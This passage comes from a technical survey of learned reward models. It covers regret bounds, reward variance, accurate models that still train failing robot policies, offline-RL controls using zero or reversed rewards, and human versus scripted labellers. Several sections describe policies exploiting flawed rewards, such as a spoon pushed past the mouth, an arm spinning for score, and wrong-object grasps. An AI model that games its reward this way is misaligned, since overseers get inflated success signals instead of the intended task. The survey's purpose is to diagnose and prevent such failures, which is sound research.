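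Another approach is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data. A strict limit on $K$ preserves the guarantee, but only relative to the best policy within that limit. Many methods instead penalise the policy's KL divergence from earlier behaviour, which is an average measure of how much the two differ. This gives weaker protection because switching entirely to behaviour that makes up a thousandth of the data produces a divergence of only $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, and a large enough false reward can outweigh the penalty.

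A reward model's errors do not necessarily occur where they do the most harm. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how reward model accuracy typically relates to policy performance in language models. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels and used each in turn as the ground truth for the others. When the policy simply picked the highest-scoring of several answers, the rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's true performance was 0.75. With PPO, which changes the policy itself, the correlation was 0.61, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

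The coverage argument helps explain the gap. Picking the best of $n$ answers makes no answer more than $n$ times as common, so $K$ is at most $n$, while PPO has no such limit. Accuracy also predicted PPO's results better when the preferred answers in the test pairs came from near the top of the true ranking, where a trained policy's answers end up.

### Accurate models that train slowly

The bounds on regret assume that training finds the policy the reward model scores highest. A reward model can rank everything correctly and still make that policy very slow to find. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for language models trained by *policy gradient*, a family of methods that raises the probability of outputs with above-average scores. If all the outputs a policy is likely to produce get nearly the same score, training barely changes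 the policy.

Training is slow when the *reward variance*, the variance of the model's scores over the current policy's outputs, is low. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. Razin and colleagues also proved that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate model trains the policy fast if it scores one good output much higher than all the others.

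In their main experiment, another reward model served as the ground truth. They made a copy of it that was perfectly accurate, because it kept the same ranking, but had smaller differences between scores. With all the models put on the same overall scale, the copy had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five learned models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. Training on the copy improved the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models.

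For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned model worked better than the ground truth, which had a variance of 0.26. This advantage may not last, since with longer training on a learned model the true reward levels off sooner and may fall. Accuracy still affects the final result of training, and it is enough by itself if the policy only picks the best of several outputs, because a perfect ranking always selects the right one.

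The same reward model can be flat for one policy and informative for another. For example, a model might score an untrained arm's movements between 0.500 and 0.501, all in the right order, and a button press at 1. An untrained policy would get almost no guidance from these scores, while a policy that already presses the button occasionally would get plenty, even though label accuracy is 100% for both.

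It is unclear how far the theorems apply to robots, because they concern a language model that receives one score for a complete answer. The comparisons between accurate and inaccurate reward models assume an even simpler policy, with a separate parameter for each answer. A robot policy receives a score at every step, and methods such as PEBBLE learn from stored experience instead of following the kind of gradient the theorems analyze. The next section includes a robot experiment in which a reward model's ordering was correct but its scores barely varied.

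## Experiments that train policies on learned and on wrong rewards

A policy trained on a learned reward can earn more scripted reward than a policy trained directly on the scripted reward. Christiano and colleagues found this in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks. With rewards learned from 700 synthetic labels, their policies nearly matched those trained on the scripted reward, and with 1,400 labels they did slightly better.

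They suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped. The model also assigns reward to steps that usually precede a high reward, so the policy gets a useful signal sooner than it would from the script. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The lead was small, each curve averaged only five runs, and training on learned rewards was less stable than training on the script, so some of the lead may be due to chance.

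Learned rewards did much worse in a variant where all the labels came from the start of training. The policy moved on to behaviour that the labels didn't cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some policies trained this way avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

### Accurate models and failed policies

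Accuracy on held-out labels may not reveal such a failure. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models that ranked more than 90% of held-out pairs correctly, then used them to train policies that mostly failed. Their three main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target, and two tasks from a simulator for assistive robots, in which a robot arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

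To make the executions varied, a share of an expert policy's actions, from none to all, was replaced by random ones. The largest training set had 324 executions, which formed 52,326 pairs, all labelled by the scripted reward. The 1,770 test pairs came from 60 other executions, so overlap between training and test data can't explain the high accuracy.

| Task | Label accuracy | Success when trained on the script | Success when trained on the model |
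|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

The success rates are averages over three training runs. These rates alone don't show whether the reward model or the reinforcement learning was at fault, so Tien and colleagues used each learned model to score both policies. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0, while the much better policy trained on the scripted reward scored only 3.4. The worse policy also scored higher in the other two tasks. Reinforcement learning had raised the learned reward, so the reward models were at fault.

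The same check had a different result for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With the largest label set, the learned reward model scored the policy trained on the scripted reward at 816 and the policy trained on the model at 191. The model ranked the two correctly, since the policy trained on it got only about a third of the other's scripted return. Reinforcement learning had failed to find behaviour that the model scored highly.

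### What the models had learned

In the feeding task, most executions approached the mouth from the front. The script penalises the distance between spoon and mouth, but the model learned to reward movement in one direction. Suppose the spoon's position is negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it:

| Spoon position | Script's distance term | A model that rewards position |
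|---|---|---|
| −20 cm | −20 | −20 |
| −5 cm | −5 | −5 |
| 10 cm | −10 | 10 |

The two functions rank every pair of positions in front of the mouth the same way, so comparisons made there can't distinguish them. During training, the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where the model's score kept rising. This is the gap in coverage that weakens the regret bounds in the previous section.

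The Reacher policy learned to fold its arm and spin. In the training data, faster joint movement correlated with slightly higher reward, and the reward model had given speed a small positive weight. The policy spun much faster than any arm in the data, so this small weight produced a large score. The itch-scratching reward model gave too much weight to two components of the robot's action, and its policy turned the last section of the arm in circles near the itch.

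*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reliance on accidental patterns in the data *reward confusion*. A policy can make the same kind of mistake even when the reward is correct. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. Failure in a new layout therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model is wrong.

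### Which changes helped

Removing inputs that don't affect the scripted reward greatly improved the Reacher policy. The more of these inputs the learned reward model received, the worse the policy did. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the scripted reward uses.

Hiding relevant inputs from the reward model caused a different failure. When the reward model had no information about what happened to the food, the policy trained on it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and 4.0% of attempts succeeded. When the reward model had all the relevant information, 97.3% succeeded. A policy trained on the scripted reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the reward model needed this information even though the policy did not. The 97.3% is far above the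 60.3% in the main feeding experiment, which suggests that results on this task depend heavily on details of the set-up.

Tien and colleagues also tested four of the flawed teachers from B-Pref, with slightly different settings. Reward models trained on labels from the random teacher or the teacher that skips pairs were at least as accurate on test pairs as the model trained on perfect labels, but the policies trained with them were far worse. The random teacher mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. In one comparison, a model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than a model with 98.5% trained on less data.

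EPIC, the distance between reward functions that ignores shaping, gave a warning only on the right data. The first two rows compare feeding models trained on different labels, and the other two compare networks of different sizes:

| Reward model | Distance from script on the preference data | Distance from script on data from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
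| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |

The noisy labels and the larger network appear to give better models on the preference data, but both comparisons reverse on the data from policy training, so a researcher with only the preference data would have chosen the wrong model both times.

The itch-scratching model failed even with perfect labels and all the relevant inputs. For a movement to count as a scratch, the tool has to touch the target, land far enough from the previous contact and not press too hard. The network didn't learn this combination. More labels and a larger network didn't solve the problem, but adding one input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved the policy.

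Two possible remedies also failed. A penalty for leaving the training data made performance worse because the policy exploited the penalty as well. In a preliminary test of fresh labels, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten executions from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with older ones, and retrained both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was still very low and the policy still performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting labels throughout training helped, but Tien and colleagues' result shows that it doesn't always prevent the failure.

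Tien and colleagues looked for tasks with this problem, so their results don't show how often it occurs. The language-model experiment by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, had a less extreme result, which suggests that a reward model's accuracy is a rough guide to the trained policy's performance.

### Success that hides a new failure

According to Liang and colleagues, *CriticHack* (2026) found that training a policy against a frozen reward model, one that stays fixed while the policy changes, can increase both successful attempts and attempts in which the robot handles the wrong object.

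The success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures can both rise if the policy originally moved nothing in many attempts. Suppose that in 100 attempts it starts with 40 successes, 5 wrong-object failures and 55 attempts that move nothing. After training, it might have 60 successes, 20 wrong-object failures and 20 attempts that move nothing. The success rate rises by 20 percentage points, but the robot picks up the wrong object four times as often.

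### Event2Reward: preference accuracy and policy training

*Event2Reward* measured preference accuracy and policy performance using different parts of the same network. The network has a vision-language model that processes the images, a *preference head* that compares two whole executions, and a *progress head* that estimates from recent images how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1.

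Only the progress head of the learned model contributes to the policy's reward. The simulator still gives a reward of 1 for success, and the program adds the change in estimated progress as potential-based shaping. A bad estimate can therefore slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. The policy learns small corrections to the actions of a frozen, pretrained robot policy.

The experiment compared several ways of training the reward model, all starting from a checkpoint that had learned to predict elapsed time in successful executions. During further training, preference labels marked which of two executions had succeeded, and *progress relations* compared moments within one execution. For example, if the robot drops a cup, the model's estimate should be lower after the drop than just before it.

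Each version then trained policies on four tasks from LIBERO-10, with five runs per task. The area under the learning curve is the average success rate over training, so a policy scores well if it learns quickly and keeps succeeding. The ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs, computed after averaging over the tasks.

| Reward model's further training | Relations satisfied | Average score range | Learning-curve area |
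|---|---|---|---|
| No learned reward | — | — | 14.9 ± 8.1% |
| Time labels | 41.62% | 0.5928 | 19.6 ± 10.1% |
| Time labels and preferences | 48.57% | 0.5676 | 19.4 ± 14.3% |
| Relations alone | 58.86% | 0.0021 | 8.3 ± 7.9% |
| Time labels and relations | 54.47% | 0.5097 | 36.7 ± 7.8% |

The preference head's accuracy on held-out pairs was 95.0% when averaged over ten tasks, 96.3% when all 433 pairs counted equally, and 98.3% when averaged over the four tasks used for policy training. But adding preferences to the time labels barely changed the learning-curve area, which was 19.4% with preferences and 19.6% without them.

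This result shows that training one head to compare executions needn't improve another head's estimates of progress. It doesn't show that a reward model with 95% accuracy trains a poor policy, because the accurate head was never used as the reward. Tien and colleagues provide more direct evidence about accurate reward models, since they trained the policy with the same function they tested on pairs.

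The runs also vary too much to rule out an effect that the averages don't show. If the runs are independent, the difference between training with and without preferences has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so preferences could have helped or harmed by 15 points without the experiment reliably detecting it.

The evidence for the progress relations is stronger. A further control sampled the training data in the same way but switched off the part of the loss that enforced the relations. Its learning-curve area was 19.1%, 17.6 points below the version that used them, with a standard error of about 5 points. The better sampling of failed executions therefore can't explain the gain on its own.

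Results still varied widely on individual tasks. On one of the four, policies trained with time labels and relations finished with an average success rate of 52.8% and a standard deviation of 48.6 points, which suggests that some runs almost always succeeded and others almost never did. Each method also had only one trained reward model, so the five runs show how much results vary when the policy is retrained, but not when the reward model is.

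### Correct order, almost no signal

The model trained on relations alone shows that a reward can order moments correctly and still give a policy almost no guidance. In one failed execution, it gave a lower score to 15 of the 16 moments sampled after the robot lost progress, but all its scores in that execution lay between 0.0013 and 0.0036.

The shaping reward depends on differences between these scores, so it added only thousandths of a point, while success at the task earned 1. This is close to having no learned reward, and given the spread, the area of 8.3% isn't clearly different from the 14.9% without one. Razin and colleagues analysed a similar case for language models, where differences between scores are too small for fast learning.

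The model's ordering was also less accurate overall than this example suggests. It satisfied 58.86% of the relations on average, while random scores would satisfy about half.

*Event2Reward* multiplied every model's shaping reward by the same constant, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem came from scale alone. Multiplying the compressed scores by about 240 would give them the same average range as the scores from the model trained on both kinds of label. If the policy then improved, the ordering of the scores would have contained useful information that the original scale had hidden. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by normalising the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before training.

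### Good policies from useless rewards

A successful policy doesn't prove that its reward model was useful. This is easiest to see in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded executions without trying new actions. To test a reward model offline, a researcher can label the recorded steps with its scores, train a policy on the labeled steps and measure the policy's return under the scripted reward.

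In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced the rewards in D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, with zero or the average reward. On many of the datasets, policies trained on these replacements did about as well as policies trained on the true rewards. A learned reward could therefore have looked excellent on those datasets without containing any information about the task.

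They calculated how much performance fell without an informative reward:

$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\max(J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{best}},0)}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{worst}}}$$

$J_{\text{true}}$ is the return of a policy trained on the true reward. $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the highest and lowest returns among three controls: training with zero rewards, training with a constant reward, and acting at random. For one HalfCheetah dataset, training on the true reward gave a return of 4,096, training on the constant reward gave 3,984, and acting at random gave −286. The degradation was $112/4382$, or about 2.5%.

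Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% degradation and kept five of the 17 datasets for their main tests. These were two maze tasks, a traffic simulation, a HalfCheetah dataset recorded from random actions, and one kitchen task for a robot arm. The maze and traffic tasks pass clearly, with degradation between 58% and 87%. HalfCheetah is right at the threshold, and the kitchen scores in the published table are rounded too coarsely to check the calculation.

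The table below shows why the control is useful by listing their results with learned rewards beside those with a constant reward. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. The learned rewards come from their method, which chooses comparisons on which an ensemble disagrees.

| Dataset | Constant reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 103.6 | 93.6 |
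| HalfCheetah, medium | 97.5 | 103.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 79.6 | 113.7 |
| Small maze | 12.8 | 93.5 |
| Medium maze | −15.9 | 86.4 |

On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, a learned reward reached 93.6% of the true reward's performance, but a constant reward did better. An almost identical score in the small maze is much stronger evidence that the learned reward works, because a constant reward reached only 12.8% there. These are averages of three runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

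A policy trained on data recorded from an expert can do the task even when the reward is zero everywhere, because many offline algorithms partly imitate the recorded actions. Advantage Weighted Regression, the algorithm used for these results, gives more weight to actions that lead to more reward than usual. With zero reward everywhere, no action has an advantage, so every action gets the same weight and the policy copies the expert.

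### Why the wrong reward can still work

A policy trained on wrong rewards can outperform the behaviour in its data, so imitation doesn't explain every case. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true reward multiplied by −1. On some Hopper datasets, policies trained on these rewards beat both the recorded behaviour and a policy that imitated it. In a few cases they also beat policies trained on the true reward.

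The explanation has two parts. First, offline algorithms are usually *pessimistic*. They can't test actions that the data doesn't cover, so they assume that the results would be bad. This encourages the policy to stay in situations that the data covers for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

Second, the way the data is collected may make it useful for a policy to stay within it. Recording stops when Hopper falls, so the data contains long stretches of upright movement but nothing that follows a fall, and a policy that avoids leaving the data learns to keep hopping. In several datasets, the longer executions also have higher returns.

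A simplified calculation shows how pessimism about unrecorded steps can outweigh a reversed reward. Suppose the reversed reward is −0.9 for each upright step, the discount is 0.99, and the algorithm assumes the worst possible reward, −1 per step, after any recording ends. Staying upright forever is worth $-0.9/(1-0.99)$, or −90. Falling after ten steps is worth about −99, with −8.6 from those steps and −90.4 from the unknown future. The policy therefore stays upright even though each upright step is penalized.

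The same mechanism can lead an agent to a goal as well as keep it from falling. Li and colleagues recorded runs in a small grid world where touching lava ended the run early, while an agent that reached a key could stay there forever. All three wrong rewards produced the same policy, which went to the key. A policy that only imitated the recorded actions failed because many of them eventually led to the lava.

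### Which datasets need a correct reward

Whether policies trained on wrong rewards perform well depends on how varied the data is and how the recordings end. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on D4RL and Meta-World. On expert data for HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker, all five algorithms reached expert performance with wrong rewards. The most pessimistic algorithms also did well with wrong rewards on datasets where recordings ended early because the robot fell.

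Wrong rewards worked less well on datasets that combined many different policies. With such data, a policy can stay within the dataset in several ways, some much worse than others, and training relies on the reward to choose between them. On most HalfCheetah datasets, improving on imitation also required a good reward, because every recording had the same length, so length gave no clue about performance. Varied data is often useful for learning, but it makes errors in the reward more harmful.

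The Meta-World results apply most directly to tests of robot reward models. For each of 15 tasks, the dataset contained 10 executions from a hand-written expert policy and 100 from the same policy with random noise. Li and colleagues tested the trained policies on 50 goals that weren't in the data. Policies trained on wrong rewards with ATAC and PSPI, two strongly pessimistic algorithms, generally succeeded about as often as policies that imitated the data, and clearly more often on some tasks, including pushing an object and inserting a peg.

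In these datasets, the algorithm treated the end of a successful execution as a state that could continue forever, while failed executions timed out after 500 steps. The recordings therefore showed which executions had succeeded even when the rewards did not. Another algorithm, CQL, was also largely insensitive to the reward for button pressing. Success on such a dataset is weak evidence that a learned reward model can detect when a button has been pressed.

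Whether a wrong reward harms a policy can depend on the algorithm as well as the dataset. Shin and colleagues found no degradation on medium-replay, a varied Hopper dataset, where a constant reward gave a return of 1,127 and the true reward gave 1,046. Li and colleagues used other algorithms on the same dataset and found that wrong rewards generally did worse than the true reward. A published list of suitable datasets therefore can't replace a control run with the algorithm being used.

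### Controls that make a policy result informative

An offline test should include policies trained on zero, constant, random and reversed rewards, with the same data and algorithm as the policy trained on the learned reward. A useful measure is the share of the remaining gap that the learned reward closes:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{J_{\text{learned}}-J_{\text{wrong}}}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{wrong}}}$$

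Here $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the return from the best of the wrong rewards. In the small maze, with a constant reward as the control, the learned reward closes about 93% of the gap. If the gap is close to zero, as on the HalfCheetah medium dataset, the ratio mostly reflects noise, and we can't learn much about the reward model from the experiment.

Li and colleagues propose a related score for the dataset itself. With $J^*$ for the best achievable return and $J_{\min}$ for the lowest return from the zero, random and reversed rewards, it is

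$$\text{data bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max(J^*-J_{\min},0)}$$

If the best return is 100, a dataset scores 5 or more when the policies trained on it with wrong rewards all return at least 80. It scores 1.25 when the lowest of those returns is 20. The score is infinite when every policy trained with a wrong reward matches the best return. When the score is high, a policy's success is weak evidence about the quality of the reward that trained it.

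Online training, where the policy tries out new actions, doesn't usually provide the same protection against a wrong reward, but it can still contain hidden information about the task. If an episode ends when a robot falls, even a constant positive reward encourages the robot to stay upright. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these early endings from their robot tasks and put a penalty in the scripted reward instead, so the reward model had to use comparisons to learn that falling was bad.

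When the learned reward supplements a success signal, the experiment also needs a run with the success signal alone to show whether the learned reward helps. On LIBERO-Goal, another group of LIBERO tasks, *Event2Reward* reports a success rate of 56.4% for policies trained with Robometer, a publicly released reward model, and 66.4% for policies trained only on the success signal. Robometer's scores therefore appear to have made learning worse. If training starts from an existing policy, the researcher also has to measure that policy's success rate before further training.

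A policy trained on the scripted reward shows what the algorithm can achieve when the reward is right. Scoring both this policy and one trained on the learned reward under both rewards, as Tien and colleagues did, helps find the cause of a failure. If the learned model gives a higher score to the policy that performs worse under the scripted reward, the model is wrong about a difference that matters. If it gives a higher score to the better policy, but training on the model doesn't produce such a policy, the policy search has failed, perhaps because the model's scores give too little guidance. To compare reward-learning methods, researchers also have to retrain the reward models, because repeated policy runs on one model don't show how much the method's results vary.

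A stricter control trains policies for opposite goals on the same dataset. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long. On average, the pole swung clockwise in view for 71 steps and anticlockwise for 72. They then learned a separate reward for each direction. The policy trained to swing the pole clockwise did so for 128 steps, and the one trained to swing it anticlockwise did so for 190. Because both directions were about equally common in the data, staying close to it couldn't have produced both results, so the difference must have come from the learned rewards.

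## Scripted teachers compared with human judges

Most of the experiments so far used the same hand-written function to label the comparisons and to score the trained policy, so they can't show whether a person watching the robot would have chosen the same segments. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* by recruiting 2,033 people in 46 countries to compare clips of a simulated two-legged walker that was learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair. They could pick a clip, call the two equally good or answer that they couldn't tell, and the most common answer became the label. The scripted teacher was B-Pref's perfect teacher, which always picks the segment with the higher partial return.

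### How often people and scripts agree

The cleanest comparison comes from the first round of labels, when the policies were still identical. The walker had explored without a task, and people judged the same 200 pairs for each of the three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues dropped 27 pairs that the crowd couldn't compare. On the rest, the crowd's label matched the script's 71% of the time for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

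Ties account for some of the mismatch. The crowd often labeled pairs as ties and the scripted teacher never did, so every tied pair counts as a disagreement. If the crowd had labeled a fifth of the pairs as ties, a 71% match overall would mean 89% agreement on the pairs where the crowd had a preference, and a 58% match would mean 73%.

The script's disagreement with people also limits how well a reward model can match them by copying the script. Suppose a model matches the script on 95% of pairs and the script matches the crowd on 71%. The model then matches the crowd on at most 76% of pairs, which happens if the crowd also disagrees with the script on every pair where the model does. At worst, it matches the crowd on 66%.

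People also disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely, was about 0.1 in the first round. With so little agreement, even a majority vote of 50 people is unreliable. If each person independently has a 55% chance of picking the scripted winner, the majority picks it only about 71% of the time, compared with more than 99% if each person has a 70% chance. The first-round mismatch could therefore come mostly from people guessing about clips of aimless flailing.

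That explanation works less well later in training. By the last round, kappa had risen to 0.45. On standing, people increasingly agreed with each other and called fewer ties, yet this task had the lowest match with the script over all of training. Independent errors would tend to cancel across 50 votes, so the participants more likely shared an idea of good standing that differs from the scripted reward.

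In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) also found high disagreement between human and scripted labels on all their tasks, which covered maze navigation, hopping and walking, and manipulation. They provided the human labels themselves and knew both robotics and the tasks well, so inexperience is an unlikely cause.

### Why they disagree

A scripted reward may leave out something that is obvious to a viewer. In one of the examples from Kim and colleagues, a four-legged robot called Ant has to cross a maze. The scripted teacher preferred a segment that ended closer to the goal, although the robot was lying on its back. The human judge chose the other segment. In a second example, the scripted teacher ignored that a walking robot was falling over. (The maze's standard reward pays only near the goal, so the teacher in the first example presumably used some measure of distance.)

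Part of this disagreement came from the labelling instructions, which required judges to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. The judges may well have done this anyway, but the experiment can't separate their own preferences from the effect of the rule. Any human study has this problem to some degree, since people need to know what the task is.

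People and scripts also receive different information. The script has exact positions and speeds, so it can distinguish two segments that look identical on video. It can also penalize things viewers can't see, such as joint torques. Human judges may also lack context. Christiano and colleagues' method failed to beat the first level of the video game Qbert with human labels, and they suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to judge.

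Human errors are also more common on some pairs than on others. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the pair. But in the first round of the walker study, about 30 pairs had a kappa of around 0.5, compared with about 0.1 overall. People judged some pairs fairly consistently and were close to guessing on many others.

Finally, "better" may have several meanings. If one robot is faster and another is safer, a judge who must pick one winner has to decide how much each quality matters, and two careful judges may decide differently. A scripted reward weights the qualities with fixed coefficients. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead let people name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and choose a winner on each. One reward model learns from all these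 labels through the usual Bradley-Terry formula, with the name of the quality as an extra input.

In one of Torne and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot should put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the starting data contains only fast executions that use the left peg and slow ones that use the right. Preferring either kind overall means giving up speed or the correct peg. Separate labels can help because they record what each execution got right. Across this and five other tasks, four of them on real robots, they report a gain of 38 percentage points over methods that use success signals or a single overall preference.

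### Partial return and regret

The standard scripted teacher adds up the rewards earned during a segment. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in the segment were. They measure this by the segment's *regret*, the amount of future reward that its actions gave up.

Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest total reward that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_H$ has

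$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t+V^*(s_H)\Big)$$

The term in brackets is the segment's total reward plus the best return still possible after it. If every action was the best available, this term equals the value at the start and the regret is zero. Partial return is the segment's total reward alone, without the values at the start and end.

Two pairs of segments show the difference. In the first pair, a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. The robot takes two steps towards the goal in one segment and two steps away from it in the other. The second pair adapts an example from Knox and colleagues, with invented numbers. In one segment, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape.

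| Segment | Value at start | Partial return | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Robot moves away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that uses partial return rates the first pair as a tie and, in the second, prefers the car about to crash. A teacher that uses regret prefers the robot that approaches the goal and the car that escapes. Most people would probably agree with the regret teacher on both pairs.

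Where chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues compare the value of each state with the expected value of the action taken there:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Regret is the advantage used in *PAWS*, measured against the best policy, with the sign reversed. It depends on a decision's expected outcome, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The Bradley-Terry formula then models human choice with regret in place of partial return, so the segment with less regret is more likely to be chosen.

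Knox and colleagues used a grid world to test which model fits people better. In it, a delivery van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and usually loses a point or two per move. They first taught participants these rewards, in dollars, and let them drive the van. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. The rank correlation was about 0.3. Regret also predicted held-out choices better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret is therefore the better model here, but neither predicts individual answers well.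 (Ties make these figures look worse, because both models always treat a tie as a coin flip.)

Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the human labels and calculated the best policy for each. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to a near-optimal policy, though regret usually gave a slightly higher return. With 18 to 90 labels, regret led to a near-optimal policy more often. The comparison favored partial return, because some of the data was collected in a second round meant only to help that model. Without this extra data, its policy did worse than random movement.

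Regret also did better with synthetic labels. In 100 randomly generated delivery tasks, each model learned from labels that fitted its own assumptions exactly, and the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model at every dataset size. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited regret labels always determine which policies are best, while unlimited partial-return labels sometimes don't. One cause is that partial-return labels can leave a constant in the reward arbitrary, and this constant can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length.

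It is unclear how far these results extend to robot arms. Calculating regret requires the value of the best policy under a reward function that is still being learned. This was manageable in the grid world with an approximation, but it would be much harder for an arm that moves continuously. Regret also assumes that viewers can recognise a good decision, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. Because the participants learned the reward function beforehand, the study shows how people apply a known reward, which may differ from how they express their own wishes.

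If people do judge by regret, label accuracy against a script can penalise a useful reward model. In a task without chance or discounting, the following score for each step explains regret labels perfectly:

$$\hat r_t=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

This is the scripted reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential, so it has the same optimal policy. A model that learned these scores from people would still mispredict some of a partial-return teacher's labels, as in the example of the two cars.

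### Policies trained on human labels

Human labels can train a policy about as well as scripted ones. On eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted labels. Depending on the task, a human label was 50% to 100% as useful as a scripted one. Small differences are weak evidence, because each human result came from a single run and one author labelled two of the eight tasks.

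On the Ant task, a policy trained on human labels scored clearly higher on the scripted reward than one trained on labels generated from that reward. This can happen because labels affect how easily a policy learns as well as what it learns. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The scripted reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it worked less well.

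The walker study had more runs and a longer record. Metcalf and colleagues trained policies with a version of PEBBLE and collected 100 usable labels every 20,000 steps. The tenth and last round came at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000. The scores are the scripted return as a share of what a policy trained directly on the script earned, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Human labels, to step 190,000 | Scripted labels, to step 190,000 | Human labels, afterwards | Scripted labels, afterwards |
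|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on the two kinds of label did equally well while labels were still being added. After that, the policies trained on scripted labels did better, by a wide margin on the standing task. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people can no longer guide a policy well once its behaviour is close to the target, because the clips become harder to tell apart. But people agreed with one another more in the later rounds, especially on standing, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

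Another possible reason is that the scores came from the scripted reward. If people wanted something slightly different, a policy that faithfully learned their preferences would score lower. Asking people to compare the finished policies would help separate the two explanations. One result suggests that the human labels missed something, because the policy that people had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once.

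In the first round, however, human labels were better. After 20,000 further steps, policies trained on them scored 0.66 on standing, 0.87 on walking and 1.01 on running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for scripted labels. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties in the crowd's labels helped, which fits B-Pref's result on Quadruped.

The match between labels is also a weak predictor of the difference between the policies. Running had the lowest match in the first round, at 58%, but the smallest difference between the two policies.

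Keeping only the labels that people agree on did not help either. Metcalf and colleagues compared training on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement to training on 100 random pairs. The random pairs gave better policies for standing (0.66 against 0.55) and walking (0.87 against 0.56), and about equally good ones for running. The pairs with the least agreement gave the worst policies on all three tasks. High-agreement pairs probably include too few examples of differences that don't matter.

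### Whether comparisons between methods carry over

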